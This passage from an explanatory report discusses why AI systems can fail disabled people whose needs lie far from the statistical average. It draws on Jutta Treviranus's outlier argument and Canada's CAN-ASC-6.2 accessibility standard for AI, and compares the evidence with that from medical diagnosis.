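Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, argues that a shortage of data about disabled people is only part of the problem. She imagines a chart on which each point represents one person's needs. Most of the points cluster in the middle, and the rest are spread out towards the edges. People near the edges are far from one another as well as from the majority.

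Two disabled people can differ more from each other than either does from the average person. Suppose one is five units from the average on a scale for vision and average on a scale for movement, while the other is average for vision and five units from the average for movement. They are √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1, units apart, but each is only five units from the average person. Data about one of them may therefore be a poor guide to the other, even if a test report counts both as disabled.

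Treviranus illustrates this with a test of models meant to guide automated vehicles at a crossing. She showed them a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. The models would have driven on and hit her. After developers trained them on more examples of people in wheelchairs, they produced the same result with greater confidence, presumably because most of the new examples moved forwards. The case shows that adding data about a broad group can fail to help an unusual member of it, though one anecdote can't show how often this happens.

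OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026) builds on the same idea, defining an outlier as a person whose data lies outside, or at the edge of, the examples a model learned from. Whether someone is an outlier therefore depends on the model and its data as well as on the person. The same person might be an outlier for a speech recogniser but not for a program that calculates their pension.

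### Canada's standard

Treviranus chaired the committee that wrote Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2, 2025). The voluntary standard uses the term *statistical discrimination* for the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average, and notes that proportional representation in the data can't fix this.

An organisation that follows the standard must check that a system is about as accurate, reliable and robust for disabled people as for others, and report disabled people's results separately. Before using a system that affects disabled people, it must pay them or their organisations to test whether the system is accessible. When it buys a system, disabled people or their organisations must also assess the system's likely impact, and neutral experts must check that it meets the standard's criteria. Accessibility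 tests don't necessarily reveal wrong decisions, though, because a blind claimant may find a form easy to complete and still get the wrong award.

Even when results for disabled people are reported separately, one average for such a varied group can hide failures for people with an uncommon condition. The standard sets no minimum sample size or maximum error rate. It emphasises processes and outcomes and leaves technical details to later guidance.

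The standard relies more on alternatives to the system. Organisations must not subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent and access to an equivalent alternative. People can ask for someone who understands the needs of disabled people in that field to decide the case themselves, supervise the system or make the final decision. The alternative must be reasonably quick and comparable in availability, cost and convenience. The standard also requires a public register of harms and contested decisions, which could reveal failures that no test set contained.

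Under one clause of the standard, if there is a threat of serious or irreversible harm, an organisation may not use a lack of "quantifiable certainty" as a reason to delay protecting people. An agency that followed the standard therefore could not defend a system by saying that nobody had measured its error rate for people with a rare disability. But the standard goes too far when it describes statistical reasoning as inaccurate or wrong for people who are not statistically average, because a system can treat an unusual person correctly if the pattern it learned also holds for her.

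### How the evidence compares with medicine

The evidence from rare disease diagnosis is stronger than most of the evidence on benefits and disability. Researchers in that field have thousands of confirmed diagnoses to test against and a randomised trial with doctors. Robodebt is strong evidence that a simple rule can harm a great many people, but the inquiry could not show how often an ordinary benefits system fails people with unusual circumstances. The evidence on speech recognition comes closest to that from medicine, since researchers usually know or can check what a speaker said.

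Part of this gap would be fairly easy to close. Where the benefit rules are clear, agencies could check thousands of invented claims in minutes, as researchers did with tax returns. Evidence is much harder to get for decisions that need judgement, such as whether a condition prevents someone from working, because experts may disagree and an appeal may be the only way to test the decision.
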